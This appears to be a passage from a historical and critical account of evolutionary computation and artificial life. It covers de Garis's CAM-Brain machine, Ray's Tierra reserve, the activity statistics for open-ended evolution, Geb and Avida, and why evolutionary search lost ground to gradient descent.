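A later experiment went against de Garis. He and Korkin evolved a module to reproduce a random curve, but the best result followed the curve fairly well only for a limited time. They called this limit the module's "evolvable capacity". To produce longer behaviours, they planned to have different modules generate successive slices of the curve. The plan meant that a person would divide up the problem once the score stopped improving, as Friedberg's group had done in 1959.

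Evolution would design only the inside of each module. An "evolutionary engineer" would decide what each module should do and how to score it, and a "brain architect" would decide how to connect the modules. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of an engineer's time for each module. The 64,000 modules they eventually planned would therefore take 32,000 hours, or about a year's work for sixteen people, not counting the time needed to design the architecture. This looks a lot like the module-by-module engineering that Hillis had rejected.

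In *Building Artificial Brains*, a student paper for a course taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, McLennan (1999) pointed out that the group thought humans could not design even a single module of about a thousand neurons, yet it planned to design the connections among 32,000 modules by hand. McLennan found it odd that no one seemed to have considered evolving the connections too. De Garis had raised that possibility in 1996, but said he had no clear answers yet. Evolving the connections would have required scoring the whole brain's behaviour.

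### A faster machine and a smaller brain

The hardware turned out well. In 1997 ATR hired Genobyte, Michael Korkin's company in Colorado, to build the CAM-Brain Machine, which used 72 chips whose circuits software could rewire. In late 1999 the machine was specified to perform 131 billion cell updates a second, more than de Garis had hoped for in 1996.

These chips could not hold tens of thousands of rules, so the group switched to a much simpler model, described in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000). A module was a cube of 13,824 cells. Trails were one cell wide and signals were single bits. Each cell held six bits of the chromosome, one for each face, which controlled the direction of growth, so growth instructions no longer travelled down the trails. The whole chromosome was 91,008 bits long.

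Evolving a module could take 60,000 tests, which the group expected the machine to finish in about a second. By the group's own count, the longest runs needed 829 billion cell updates. At 131 billion updates a second, those runs would take about six seconds, compared with 69 minutes on the CAM-8.

Meanwhile the planned brain had shrunk. De Garis, in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a 1997 talk, still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. In December 1998 he and his colleagues were planning for 40 million at most, though they wrote that the billion was reachable "if we really want". De Garis, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, an abstract from about the same time, called the billion the "original aim". The figure then rose to 74.5 million, which Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999), in *CoDi Technique*, gave for a machine that could now handle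 64,640 modules. An article by de Garis in Times Higher Education mentioned plans for a second machine that would support a billion. By February 2001 the first brain was to have nearly 100 million neurons and the billion was about four years away, according to de Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*

All the later figures are for capacity. Each module had room for one neuron in every block of twelve cells, or 1,152 neurons, so 64,640 modules could hold 74.5 million. Nobody had filled that space with working circuits. When Buller and colleagues wrote, the group had evolved its modules one at a time, in software simulations.

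Those modules did simple jobs. One computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Another, with about 150 neurons, stayed silent for 30 ticks, fired for 20, then stopped. Buller and colleagues evolved a memory unit that switched on after four pulses at one input and off after four at another. It passed all 32 tests held out of its training. This is decent evidence that the simplified model could produce useful parts.

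The result de Garis and colleagues were proudest of is less convincing. They evolved what they called a Hubel-Wiesel line motion detector, after the neuroscientists who found cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines moving at particular angles and speeds. Over about 90 ticks, the module fired 35 more times for a line moving down a grid than for random dots. But the group didn't report testing it on lines moving at other angles or speeds, so a circuit that responded to any regular pattern might have scored just as well.

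### Robokoneko

The first brain was to control Robokoneko, a life-size robot kitten about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera for an eye and a radio link to the machine. De Garis and colleagues wrote that they chose a kitten to attract media attention, which they hoped would bring in funding after 2001. In an interview for Bashor (1999), *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, de Garis said the kitten would be a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour.

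That is a fair goal for a toy, but it would be impractical as a fitness function, because sixty thousand half-hour tests would take more than three years of nonstop testing. The CAM-Brain Machine could test a circuit in about a tenth of a millisecond because the whole test took place inside the machine, which compared the circuit's output with a target someone had supplied. It could not test whether a movement would make a kitten walk.

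The group therefore planned to evolve the movements on an ordinary computer with commercial physics software, then use them as targets for the machine. According to McLennan, even this was too slow with the full kitten model, so they substituted a crude kitten made of blocks and wrote approximate starting values into the first population by hand. By March 1999 the block kitten could walk, veer left, bow and stretch. No physical robot existed. In January 1999 de Garis had expected one within a couple of years, and he and Korkin still put it about two years off in their article, which was online in February 2001.

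### The artilect forecasts

De Garis was much bolder about the distant future. In 1996 he predicted that late in the twenty-first century people would face "artilects", artificial intellects vastly superior to the human brain. He later calculated that an asteroid-sized artilect storing one bit on each of 10⁴⁰ atoms, with each bit flipping 10¹⁵ times a second, could perform 10⁵⁵ flips a second, compared with his estimate of 10¹⁶ for a human brain.

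This calculation covers matter and switching speeds but not where the artilect's program would come from. De Garis conceded that speed and size do not automatically produce intelligence. CAM-Brain's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether artilects can be built, as success with a robot kitten would have been.

De Garis expected twenty-first-century politics to be dominated by the question of whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" would fear extermination and be willing to kill the Cosmists to prevent it. He thought the war between them would kill billions. He based that figure on about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century and allowed for better weapons, so it is little more than a guess. He said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. He wanted a public debate before it was too late, but did not think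 work on artificial brains should stop, because they would be too useful for the next 30 years or so.

### Starlab and the end of the project

In February 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four CAM-Brain Machines for half a million dollars. The writer Damien Broderick (2002) relayed de Garis's account of what followed to a mailing list, in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The machine arrived that summer. Starlab's old building had poor air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut off the building's power. It worked properly after the laboratory moved, but by then Starlab's chief executive apparently thought it was a dud and had not paid the full price. The machine's designer, who could update it over the internet, switched it off. De Garis hoped that a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt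 in mid-2001, by which time he had seen the machine running for only about a month.

De Garis was not a neutral witness, since he had invested $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and blamed both the chief executive and the designer. Still, his account plausibly explains why that particular machine stopped.

Starlab's bankruptcy can't explain why de Garis never built a billion-neuron brain. The target had dropped to 40 million neurons more than a year before he went to Brussels. Research on a CAM-Brain Machine had begun in December 1999, and in 2001 his group was still publishing its first results from single modules evolved on the hardware. The group had 64,000 modules to specify and no architecture to put them in, so a few more months at Starlab would not have been nearly enough.

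Independent assessments of the project are scarce. McLennan's paper dates from the month Genobyte finished the machine, so its criticisms concern the plan and don't draw on tests of the hardware. McLennan gives the group the benefit of the doubt, which makes the paper's objection to the architecture harder to dismiss as hostility. In 2003 Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout presented *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, so at least two engineers were willing to design by hand the kind of circuit de Garis had thought only evolution could produce.

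The project tested de Garis's belief that speed was the bottleneck. He got the speed he had asked for, but his plan still left people to decide what thousands of modules should do, score them and fit them together. Nobody ever assembled the brain, so the project did not test whether an evolved brain would work. It might have gone differently if de Garis had had a good way to score a whole brain at every stage of its development.

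By August 2002 he had given up on evolution himself. His new group was working on quantum algorithms that he said could measure the fitness of every possible chromosome at once, and he predicted that quantum computing would largely kill off evolutionary computation. But a quantum computer can't simply read out all those answers. Without clues about where to look, even an ideal quantum search needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates. For a 91,008-bit chromosome, that number has nearly 13,700 digits.

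## Whether digital evolution keeps producing complexity

While de Garis was evolving circuits at ATR, Thomas Ray was working on a different problem in the same laboratory. Tierra, his world of self-copying programs, had produced parasites and then hosts that resisted them, but nothing much more elaborate. In *Evolution of Complexity*, an article from the end of the 1990s, Ray wrote that after a long period of rich adaptation the original system always entered "permanent evolutionary stasis". Evolving a mind this way would require populations that kept becoming more complex for as long as the computer ran. From the mid-1990s, researchers tried to build such systems and to measure whether they had succeeded.

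### Ray's network reserve

Ray blamed the simplicity of Tierra's world. On a single computer, nothing could beat a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copied itself quickly. A more complicated program took longer to copy and gained nothing. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked people to run Tierra in the background on thousands of computers connected to the internet. According to Slack's 1994 magazine article *Virtual Evolution*, he had estimated that a single machine big enough for the job would cost $300 million.

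The network's unevenness was part of its appeal. Tierra would run on a computer only when the owner was not using the machine, so processor time would be plentiful on some machines at some hours and scarce on others. An organism that could find idle machines and move to them would have an advantage over one that only copied itself. Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet each day to stay on the night side. They would also have to avoid crowding onto the same machine.

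Ray expected further complexity to come from the organisms adapting to one another, as it does in rainforests on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live on little more than sand, air, water and sunlight.

He hoped this would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion. He wrote that trying to produce complexity with evolution would probably be hopeless if natural complexity had built up at a steady pace, but he thought the Cambrian explosion might have increased it by eight orders of magnitude in three million years. He did not explain how he got this figure. By his own dates, life had spent nearly three billion years as single cells before the explosion began. Even if such explosions are a general property of evolution, programs of under a hundred bytes could have been very far from one.

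Ray deliberately set the organisms no task. He argued that farmers bred high-yield corn from wild corn, but that nobody could have bred corn from algae, because people who had seen only algae could not have imagined corn or known which algae to select. He wanted "digital naturalists" to watch the reserve, capture any organism that did something useful, breed it and neuter it before sale. He expected evolution to produce programs good at navigating networks, but thought it was the wrong way to make accounting software.

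Ray's long-term hopes went further. *Natural Evolution in an Artificial Medium* (Ray, 1995) said that evolution in computers could presumably produce enough complexity to lead to "sentient and eventually intelligent beings", though they might be too alien for people to recognise. He gave no date. In *Commitment*, the part of the proposal addressed to volunteers, he admitted that nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve, but said a few years would probably give a sense of the possibilities.

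Ray and his colleague Joseph Hart started Network Tierra with a hand-written organism of ten "cells", parts of a program that ran at the same time. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, divide these cells into two tissues. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the genetic code. Eight sensory cells each collected data from a different computer, then together chose the one with the best conditions for the offspring. Ray counted cells as different types if they ran different instructions, so the organism began with two types. His measure of success was whether a third evolved.

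A third type did evolve when the sensory cells split into two groups that did different parts of the original job. Ray took this as the first sign that the system could produce the kind of increase seen in the Cambrian. The result met his criterion, but the criterion was modest, because he had supplied the division between copying and sensing and evolution had subdivided one of the two jobs. He acknowledged that cells can differ in trivial ways, so a person had to study the evolved machine code to judge whether a difference mattered.

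### Counting useful innovations

Ray's difficulty was common because researchers had not agreed on a measure of complexity. Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, and the physicist Norman Packard proposed measuring adaptation instead. Their method needs only a record of which components existed when. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of fossil animals.

Activity statistics are based on the idea that useful innovations last. A component's activity is the number of time steps in which it has existed. Suppose that at step 10 a population contains three genotypes, which appeared at steps 1, 6 and 9. Their activities are 10, 5 and 2. The diversity, or number of different genotypes, is 3, the total activity is 17, and the mean activity is about 5.7. Another statistic, new activity, covers only components whose activity has just become high enough to suggest that they are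 useful. It shows whether innovations are still arriving.

Components can also last through luck. To allow for this, researchers run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real population. Whenever an organism is born in the real population, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies too. Both populations have the same mutation rate. Genotypes in the shadow spread only by chance, so activity well above the shadow's level is evidence of adaptation.

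*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied the method to two simple systems. One of these, Evita, held self-copying programs like Tierra's but did not allow parasites. Most of the large gains in copying speed came at the very start of a run, and the population then drifted among programs that did equally well.

In the other system, Bugs, agents fed on square blocks of nine sites. All the agents on a block usually followed the same circuit, which kept them from colliding, and a longer circuit fed more agents. The population made at least three major improvements in the first fifth of the run, then it too began to drift. A circuit on a block could visit at most nine sites, and the agents had little else to get better at. The population still had plenty of new genotypes to try, since up to 10³² were possible.

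Bedau and his colleagues found a very different pattern in two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity and total activity had risen faster than linearly since the Cambrian, despite several mass extinctions.

The biosphere is far larger and older than any simulation, but Bedau and colleagues were confident that giving Evita and Bugs more space and time would not change the shape of their curves. They thought the important difference was that living things keep creating new ways to live, which other organisms then exploit, while the agents in these models barely interacted. But they also noticed that the fossil curve resembled the early part of the Bugs curve. Life on Earth might also level off eventually, and we can't rule this out from the fossils.

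The next test was on a system with plenty of interaction. In John Holland's Echo, agents fight, trade and mate according to whether strings of letters in their chromosomes match. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sorted the results into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
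| 1: no adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates or little interaction |
| 2: bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

In class 3, diversity grows without limit, and so does total activity, which is diversity multiplied by mean activity. The three researchers varied Echo's mutation rate, interaction rate and resource tax on agents, but never saw class 3. They suspected that no existing artificial system had reached it, and ranked creating one that did among the field's highest priorities.

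The table makes the comparison look more even than it is. Each Echo run had a single site with a fixed supply of resources, so its diversity could hardly have grown forever. The fossil record had no shadow, because Bedau and his colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Their definition of "unbounded" requires growth at least in proportion to time, so a system that kept improving forever but more and more slowly would count as bounded. Still, the simulations and the fossils differed so much that these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

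### Geb and the test for unbounded evolution

Alastair Channon, a British researcher, thought his system, Geb, might pass. He and Robert Damper had built it to evolve intelligent behaviour. They argued in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* that people do not understand intelligence well enough to program it. Like Ray, they rejected a written fitness function and left selection to the agents. Geb is a flat world of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genes grow a small neural network that controls turning, moving, mating and killing. Agents die only through the actions of other agents.

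In every early run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate with whatever was in front of it. Its members stayed active by using their neighbours' signals as input. Later, "rebels" appeared that could turn to face these agents and keep facing them while attacking. After that, the evolved networks became too hard to interpret, and Channon and Damper admitted it was "hard to tell" whether anything new was still emerging.

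The activity statistics could be used to test this without understanding the behaviour. In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon counted genes that helped build the agents' networks. His typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity was bounded because the small population had room for only one or two species at a time, but new genes kept proving useful and mean activity kept rising. Bedau, Snyder and Packard had mentioned this combination in a footnote as another way for total activity to grow without limit, and said they had never observed it. By their test, Geb was the first artificial system to show unbounded evolution.

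Channon then looked for faults in the test, and one was its use of a mean. If a population has fifty genes, and one lasts forever while the other forty-nine come and go, the mean rises by a fiftieth of a point every time step even though nothing else accumulates. The median, the value of the middle gene, would be safer, but it seemed to level off once he had adjusted it using the shadow. He did not trust that result either, because the shadow had been evolving at random for millions of steps and no longer resembled the population it was supposed to match. He concluded that the results were encouraging but not conclusive.

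Channon fixed both problems in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). The program now reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps. A gene gained a point only if it survived in the real population and disappeared from the shadow, and it lost a point if the reverse happened. The median also kept rising on this stricter test. Three of the twenty runs effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributed such failures to the small population.

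Adam Stout and Lee Spector had meanwhile tried to get systems that nobody would call lifelike to pass the revised test, and failed. Their failure is good support for the method. Channon reported that researchers had also applied the test to Tierra-like programs, to evolving strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and to several other models, and that none had passed before Geb.

In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Russell Standish of the University of New South Wales measured Ecolab, a simple mathematical model of an evolving ecology. Ecolab fell into class 1 with mutation switched off, class 3 at intermediate mutation rates, and class 2 at high rates. Standish put the biosphere in a separate class 4, so a system can reach class 3 on that scale and still lack something that life on Earth has.

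Geb's success is fairly strong evidence that useful genes kept accumulating for as long as Channon watched. But the statistics measure only how long genes last, and a gene that stops neighbours from killing an agent can be useful without making the agent more intelligent. Judging Geb as a route to machine intelligence would also require knowing whether its agents were becoming more complex.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon measured each agent's complexity by counting the different genes that helped to build its network. The size of the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent both limited this count. Channon increased the length of the world from 10 squares to 80 and the neuron limit from 20 to 160, with twenty runs for each combination. The complexity of the most complex agent levelled off when he raised only one limit, but continued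 to grow, though only logarithmically, when he raised both.

Logarithmic growth means that each doubling of the limits adds about the same amount of complexity. If a doubling added one gene, adding ten genes would require limits about a thousand times higher, and adding twenty would require limits about a million times higher. Some of Channon's runs had already taken years. Other systems might do better, but in the one with the best claim to open-ended evolution, extra computing added very little complexity.

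### Stepping stones in Avida

In 1993, Christoph Adami and colleagues began developing Avida, a system that rewarded self-copying programs for doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce a feature that needs many parts working together. Richard Lenski, who led the research, was a microbiologist known for evolving bacteria in the laboratory.

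The most complex feature in the experiment was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Given 1100 and 1010, it outputs 1001. The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, along with instructions that fetch the inputs and store intermediate results in the right order.

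The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. In 50 populations, the system gave organisms extra processor time for performing any of nine functions, with more time for harder ones. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations, the system rewarded only EQU, which evolved in none of them.

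The large reward for EQU made no difference in the second set because simpler functions earned nothing. An organism with half the code needed for EQU copied itself no faster than one with none, so selection did not preserve the parts. Minsky had described this kind of flat landscape in 1961, after Friedberg's experiments. When the simpler functions also earned rewards, selection preserved pieces of code that later became parts of EQU. The first organisms to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the ancestor by many more, a good number of which were essential to the new function.

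Populations reached EQU by different routes, and no particular intermediate step was necessary. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve something complicated, because the designer does not have to know the exact path.

But the designer still has to reward some intermediate steps. Lenski and his colleagues chose nine functions so closely related that code for one was often useful for another, and they set larger rewards for harder functions. Nobody knew how to write such a list for thinking, and Hillis's plan had the same gap. Even with a good list, 27 of the 50 populations failed to evolve EQU in the time available. EQU was also the hardest function rewarded, so the experiment did not test whether complexity would keep increasing beyond it.

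Stephen Talbott of the Nature Institute objected to the whole approach in a 2007 article. Adami replied that the purpose of science is to make predictions, not to describe the character of real things. Talbott (2008), in *Digital Evolution?*, answered that a programmer can kill off digital organisms or make them thrive by changing a setting or two, and that researchers don't try to match those settings to anything in living creatures. Talbott was right that Avida can't show how often nature provides such convenient steps. His objection is much weaker against the comparison between the two sets of populations, because they differed only in their rewards. Adami could have defended that comparison without giving up on describing real things.

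### The field takes stock, 2000 to 2002

In 2000, ten years after Tierra, nine leading researchers, including Bedau, Packard, Adami and Ray, published "Open problems in artificial life", a list of fourteen unsolved problems. These included creating a simple organism from non-living molecules, determining what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life, and demonstrating the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system.

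In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, Rodney Brooks, who had earlier expected people to evolve the equivalent of human intelligence in a computer, observed that artificial-life systems did interesting things for a while but did not go on to surprise their makers as living things do. He considered four possible reasons. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their models might be too simple, or their computers might be too slow. Brooks gave the most attention to the fourth, that biologists and computer scientists were all missing something fundamental about living systems, perhaps a mathematical idea nobody had thought of yet.

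Brooks's essay identifies the problem better than it explains it. If the problem were a lack of computing power, faster machines should bring steady improvement, and if it were wrong settings, somebody should eventually find the right ones. The hypothesis that an idea is missing predicts almost nothing until someone finds the idea. But Brooks's willingness to consider it shows how much confidence had fallen since the late 1980s, when many in the field thought they already had the essential ingredients.

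In his 2002 essay *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray accepted that computers would someday match the brain's raw computing power, but denied that intelligence would necessarily follow, since somebody still had to organise that power. He also rejected Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. He argued that a brain works through chemistry, from packets of neurotransmitters to hormones in the blood, and that a metal copy could not work in the same way.

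Ray also wrote that evolution in computers, his own method, had "a very limited record of accomplishments", and that the evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly six billion bits, about a million times more. He thought it would be a spectacular success if digital evolution came within several orders of magnitude of natural evolution, but that it might also fall ten orders short, and he saw no evidence either way.

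Ray also qualified the main argument for digital evolution. He had long said that evolution was the only process proven to produce intelligence, but he now added that the proof came from carbon chemistry. Evolution might do poorly in computers, he suggested, just as an artist who is brilliant in oils might be hopeless in stone. This is a large concession, because the speed of computers doesn't help if evolution doesn't work in them.

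Ray still proposed digital reserves as a route to AI, partly because he doubted that people could write the software themselves. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could manage hundreds of millions. Engineers did better than he expected, and by 2015 Google kept about two billion lines of code in a single shared repository. His other reason was that people know only one kind of intelligence and might never think of the forms that suit a computer, whereas evolution isn't limited by human preconceptions. He offered this as a reason to explore, and called the prospect of creating anything as complex as a human mind "absolutely uncertain".

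### Open-ended evolution since 2015

Researchers still disagreed about what they were trying to produce. Participants in a 2015 workshop nearly agreed that an open-ended system must keep producing new kinds of organisms, but only some wanted to require growing complexity as well.

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, from the same year, proposes five conditions as both necessary and sufficient:

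- Individuals must reproduce robustly.
- The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
- Individuals must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves.
- Mutation must usually offer paths from one viable individual to others.
- Something must keep driving evolution onward.

The list fits the earlier failures quite well. Friedberg's machine code lacked the paths, Bugs lacked the variety, and Tierra lost its drive once the programs could copy themselves about as fast as possible. But a condition such as "a drive for continued evolution" nearly restates the goal, and a programmer who accepted all five conditions would still have to work out how to meet them.

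One way to maintain the drive is to evolve the problems along with the organisms, as Hillis did with his sorting networks. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber introduced POET, which evolved obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tried walkers from one course on others. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not solve when it started on them directly.

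The original program eventually stopped producing much that was new, because it could vary only a few features of the courses, such as the width of the gaps. In 2020 the team introduced a more flexible way to generate terrain and began keeping a running total of courses that were both new and solved. The total leveled off in the old system but was still rising at the end of the runs in the new one. Even so, every course was a strip of ground to walk across, so the system rewarded only better walking.

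Other researchers returned to worlds without a set task. Lenia is a cellular automaton in which cells take a continuous range of values, and its patterns can glide and pulse like microscopic animals. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2023) calls open-endedness one of the grand challenges of both AI and artificial life, and describes large Lenia worlds in which patterns carried their own genes and copied themselves. The simulations produced varied and novel patterns for a time, but then fast-expanding ones took over. Ray had described nearly the same outcome in Tierra almost thirty years earlier, on far slower computers.

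The 2023 paper suggested conserving mass as one remedy, so that a pattern could not grow out of nothing. Erwan Plantec and colleagues had been developing a mass-conserving version called Flow-Lenia, and in 2025 they reported using evolutionary activity to study worlds in which several species competed. Conserving mass removes the easiest way to win, much as parasites removed the easiest way for Hillis's networks to pass their tests, but it does not guarantee that the next easiest way will be more interesting.

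Researchers have made clearer progress on how self-copying begins. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The system repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result, which could overwrite itself, and separated them again. Nobody supplied an ancestor or a fitness function, but in about 40% of runs self-copying programs appeared and spread within 16,000 rounds. Ray had written his ancestor by hand, so the experiment did without one of the largest human contributions to Tierra. Once copying begins, though, the programs compete to copy quickly, as Ray's did.

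## Why evolutionary search lost ground to gradient descent

Engineers who used evolutionary search to design circuits or schedules wanted one good solution and wrote a fitness function that rewarded it, so they didn't need evolution to continue indefinitely. Even so, neural networks trained by gradient descent overtook evolutionary methods on most of the problems AI researchers cared about. Researchers have offered several technical explanations, but some of the weaknesses they cite also affect gradient descent.

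### Schemas and the Royal Road

For years the usual explanation of why genetic algorithms worked was Holland's schema theorem. A schema is a pattern with some positions left open. The schema 1###1, for instance, matches every five-bit string that begins and ends with 1. If *m* strings in the population match a schema, the theorem puts the expected number of matches in the next generation at no less than

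*m* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *f* is the average score of the matching strings, *F* is the average score of the whole population, and *p* is the chance that recombination or mutation breaks the pattern. Recombination cuts strings at random points, so it is more likely to break a long pattern, and mutation is more likely to break a pattern with many fixed positions. Short patterns with few fixed positions and above-average scores should therefore spread.

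In Goldberg's five-bit example, two of the four starting strings began with 1. Their average fitness was 468.5, compared with 292.5 for the whole population. Given these averages, and because no crossover cut can break a pattern with one fixed position, the schema theorem gives an expected 3.2 such strings in the next generation. There were three, but their advantage over the average had shrunk from 60% to 22% because they now made up most of the population. For the pattern 1###1, the theorem guarantees no matches, since every possible cut falls between the two ends. The number of matches still rose from one to two because recombination produced each match by joining ends from different parents, and the theorem does not count patterns created this way.

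Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, argued that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. It holds on every problem, including those where genetic algorithms do badly. Predicting progress also requires knowing whether good parents tend to have good offspring, which earlier interpretations had tacitly assumed. Altenberg derived a "missing" schema theorem that states this condition explicitly.

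Holland's building-block hypothesis does make a prediction, which is that genetic algorithms do well when good short patterns can combine into better long ones. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, describe a problem they built to have exactly this property. Each string had 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight 1s earned 8 points and an incomplete block earned nothing. They called the problem a Royal Road because they expected it to lead a genetic algorithm straight to the answer. They expected hill climbing to do poorly, since eight bits had to be right before the score changed. They ran each method 200 times:

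| Method | Average number of strings tested before finding the answer |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Never found it within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Never found it within 256,000 |

The two methods that failed moved only when a single flip raised the score. If a block has six 1s and two 0s, changing just one of the 0s doesn't raise the score, so these methods got stuck and had to start again from a new random string. The winning method flipped one random bit and kept the new string if its score was equal or higher. Accepting ties let it move through the kind of flat region Minsky had described until it happened to complete a block.

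Hitchhiking slowed the genetic algorithm down. When a string completed a block, its descendants spread quickly through the population, carrying with them any 0s it had elsewhere. The same thing happened on a small scale in Goldberg's example, where the only 1 in the middle position died out.

Mitchell and her colleagues then worked out when a genetic algorithm should beat the hill climber. The hill climber wastes many of its flips on blocks it has already finished, and their formula predicts that it needs about 6,550 tests, close to what they measured. An idealised genetic algorithm, which tries a fresh random string each time and stores every new block it finds, would need only about 700, but the blocks must be specified in advance. In a harder version with 128 bits and weaker selection, which preserved more variety, the real genetic algorithm reached the second and third of four levels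 much faster than the hill climber, but neither reached the fourth within a million tests.

Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, concluded that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to determine which problems suit genetic algorithms. Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, cited Forrest and Mitchell's work and another case in which a simpler search had outperformed a genetic algorithm. These results damage Holland's account of recombination but do much less harm to evolutionary search in general, because random-mutation hill climbing is itself mutation and selection with a population of one, much like the method Fogel, Owens and Walsh used in 1965.

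### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorem covers methods that learn about a problem only from the scores of the candidates they test, and it doesn't count repeat tests of the same candidate.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1. This gives eight possible problems. A search may test two candidates and succeeds if it finds a 1. One search tests A and then B, and another tests A and then C. When A scores 1, as it does in four of the problems, both succeed. The other four problems are:

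| Score of B | Score of C | Testing A then B | Testing A then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Each search succeeds on six of the eight problems. Choosing between B and C after seeing A's score wouldn't help, because across the eight problems A's score carries no information about B's or C's.

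Wolpert and Macready's no free lunch theorem rules out a universal optimiser, so evolutionary search cannot work well on every problem. But the theorem applies equally to hill climbing and random guessing. It also gives every possible problem equal weight, and in most possible problems similar candidates have unrelated scores. In real problems, similar candidates usually have similar scores. A small change to a good bridge, for example, normally leaves a fairly good bridge. Wolpert and Macready say that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems people use it on.

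The theorem as stated doesn't cover training a network by gradient descent, because that method uses the formula inside the network as well as the resulting score. The theorem therefore can't show that gradient descent is better or worse than evolution. It does support Ray's 2002 concession that evolution's success in carbon chemistry might not carry over to computers.

### Programs that grow without improving

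Genetic programming is also prone to bloat. Over a long run, the programs get bigger while their scores barely improve, and much of the extra code does nothing.

One cause of bloat is that useless code protects useful code. The formula (*x* × *x* × *x*) + *x* makes a tree of seven parts, and replacing any of them will probably spoil it. If the program also adds zero times some branch of 30 parts, the tree has 40 parts, and three quarters of random replacements fall in the branch, where they change nothing. The bloated program scores no better than the original, but its offspring are more likely to keep its score. Another cause is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a population drifting among equally good programs tends towards longer ones.

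Bloat makes every test slower, and swaps inside dead code waste trials. The standard remedies are to cap program size, as Koza did, or to subtract points for length. Both help, but too strong a penalty favours tiny programs that do very little. With ordinary gradient descent, the engineer fixes the network's size in advance, so it can't grow during training. This is a practical advantage, but bloat doesn't show that useful programs can't evolve.

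### Scores that mislead

A fitness function is deceptive if following it leads away from the solution. For example, robots evolved to escape from a maze might be scored by how close they end up to the exit. If a dead end stops just short of the exit, robots that enter it outscore those that set off along the roundabout route out, so selection fills the population with robots stuck in the dead end.

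In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which they tested on robots navigating a maze. It scores each robot by the average distance from where it ends up to the nearest endpoints of other robots, past and present, regardless of where the exit is. Once several robots have finished in a dead end, others that finish there score almost nothing, so the population spreads out until a robot happens to reach the exit. In a maze designed to be deceptive, novelty search succeeded in nearly every run, whereas selection for closeness to the exit rarely did.

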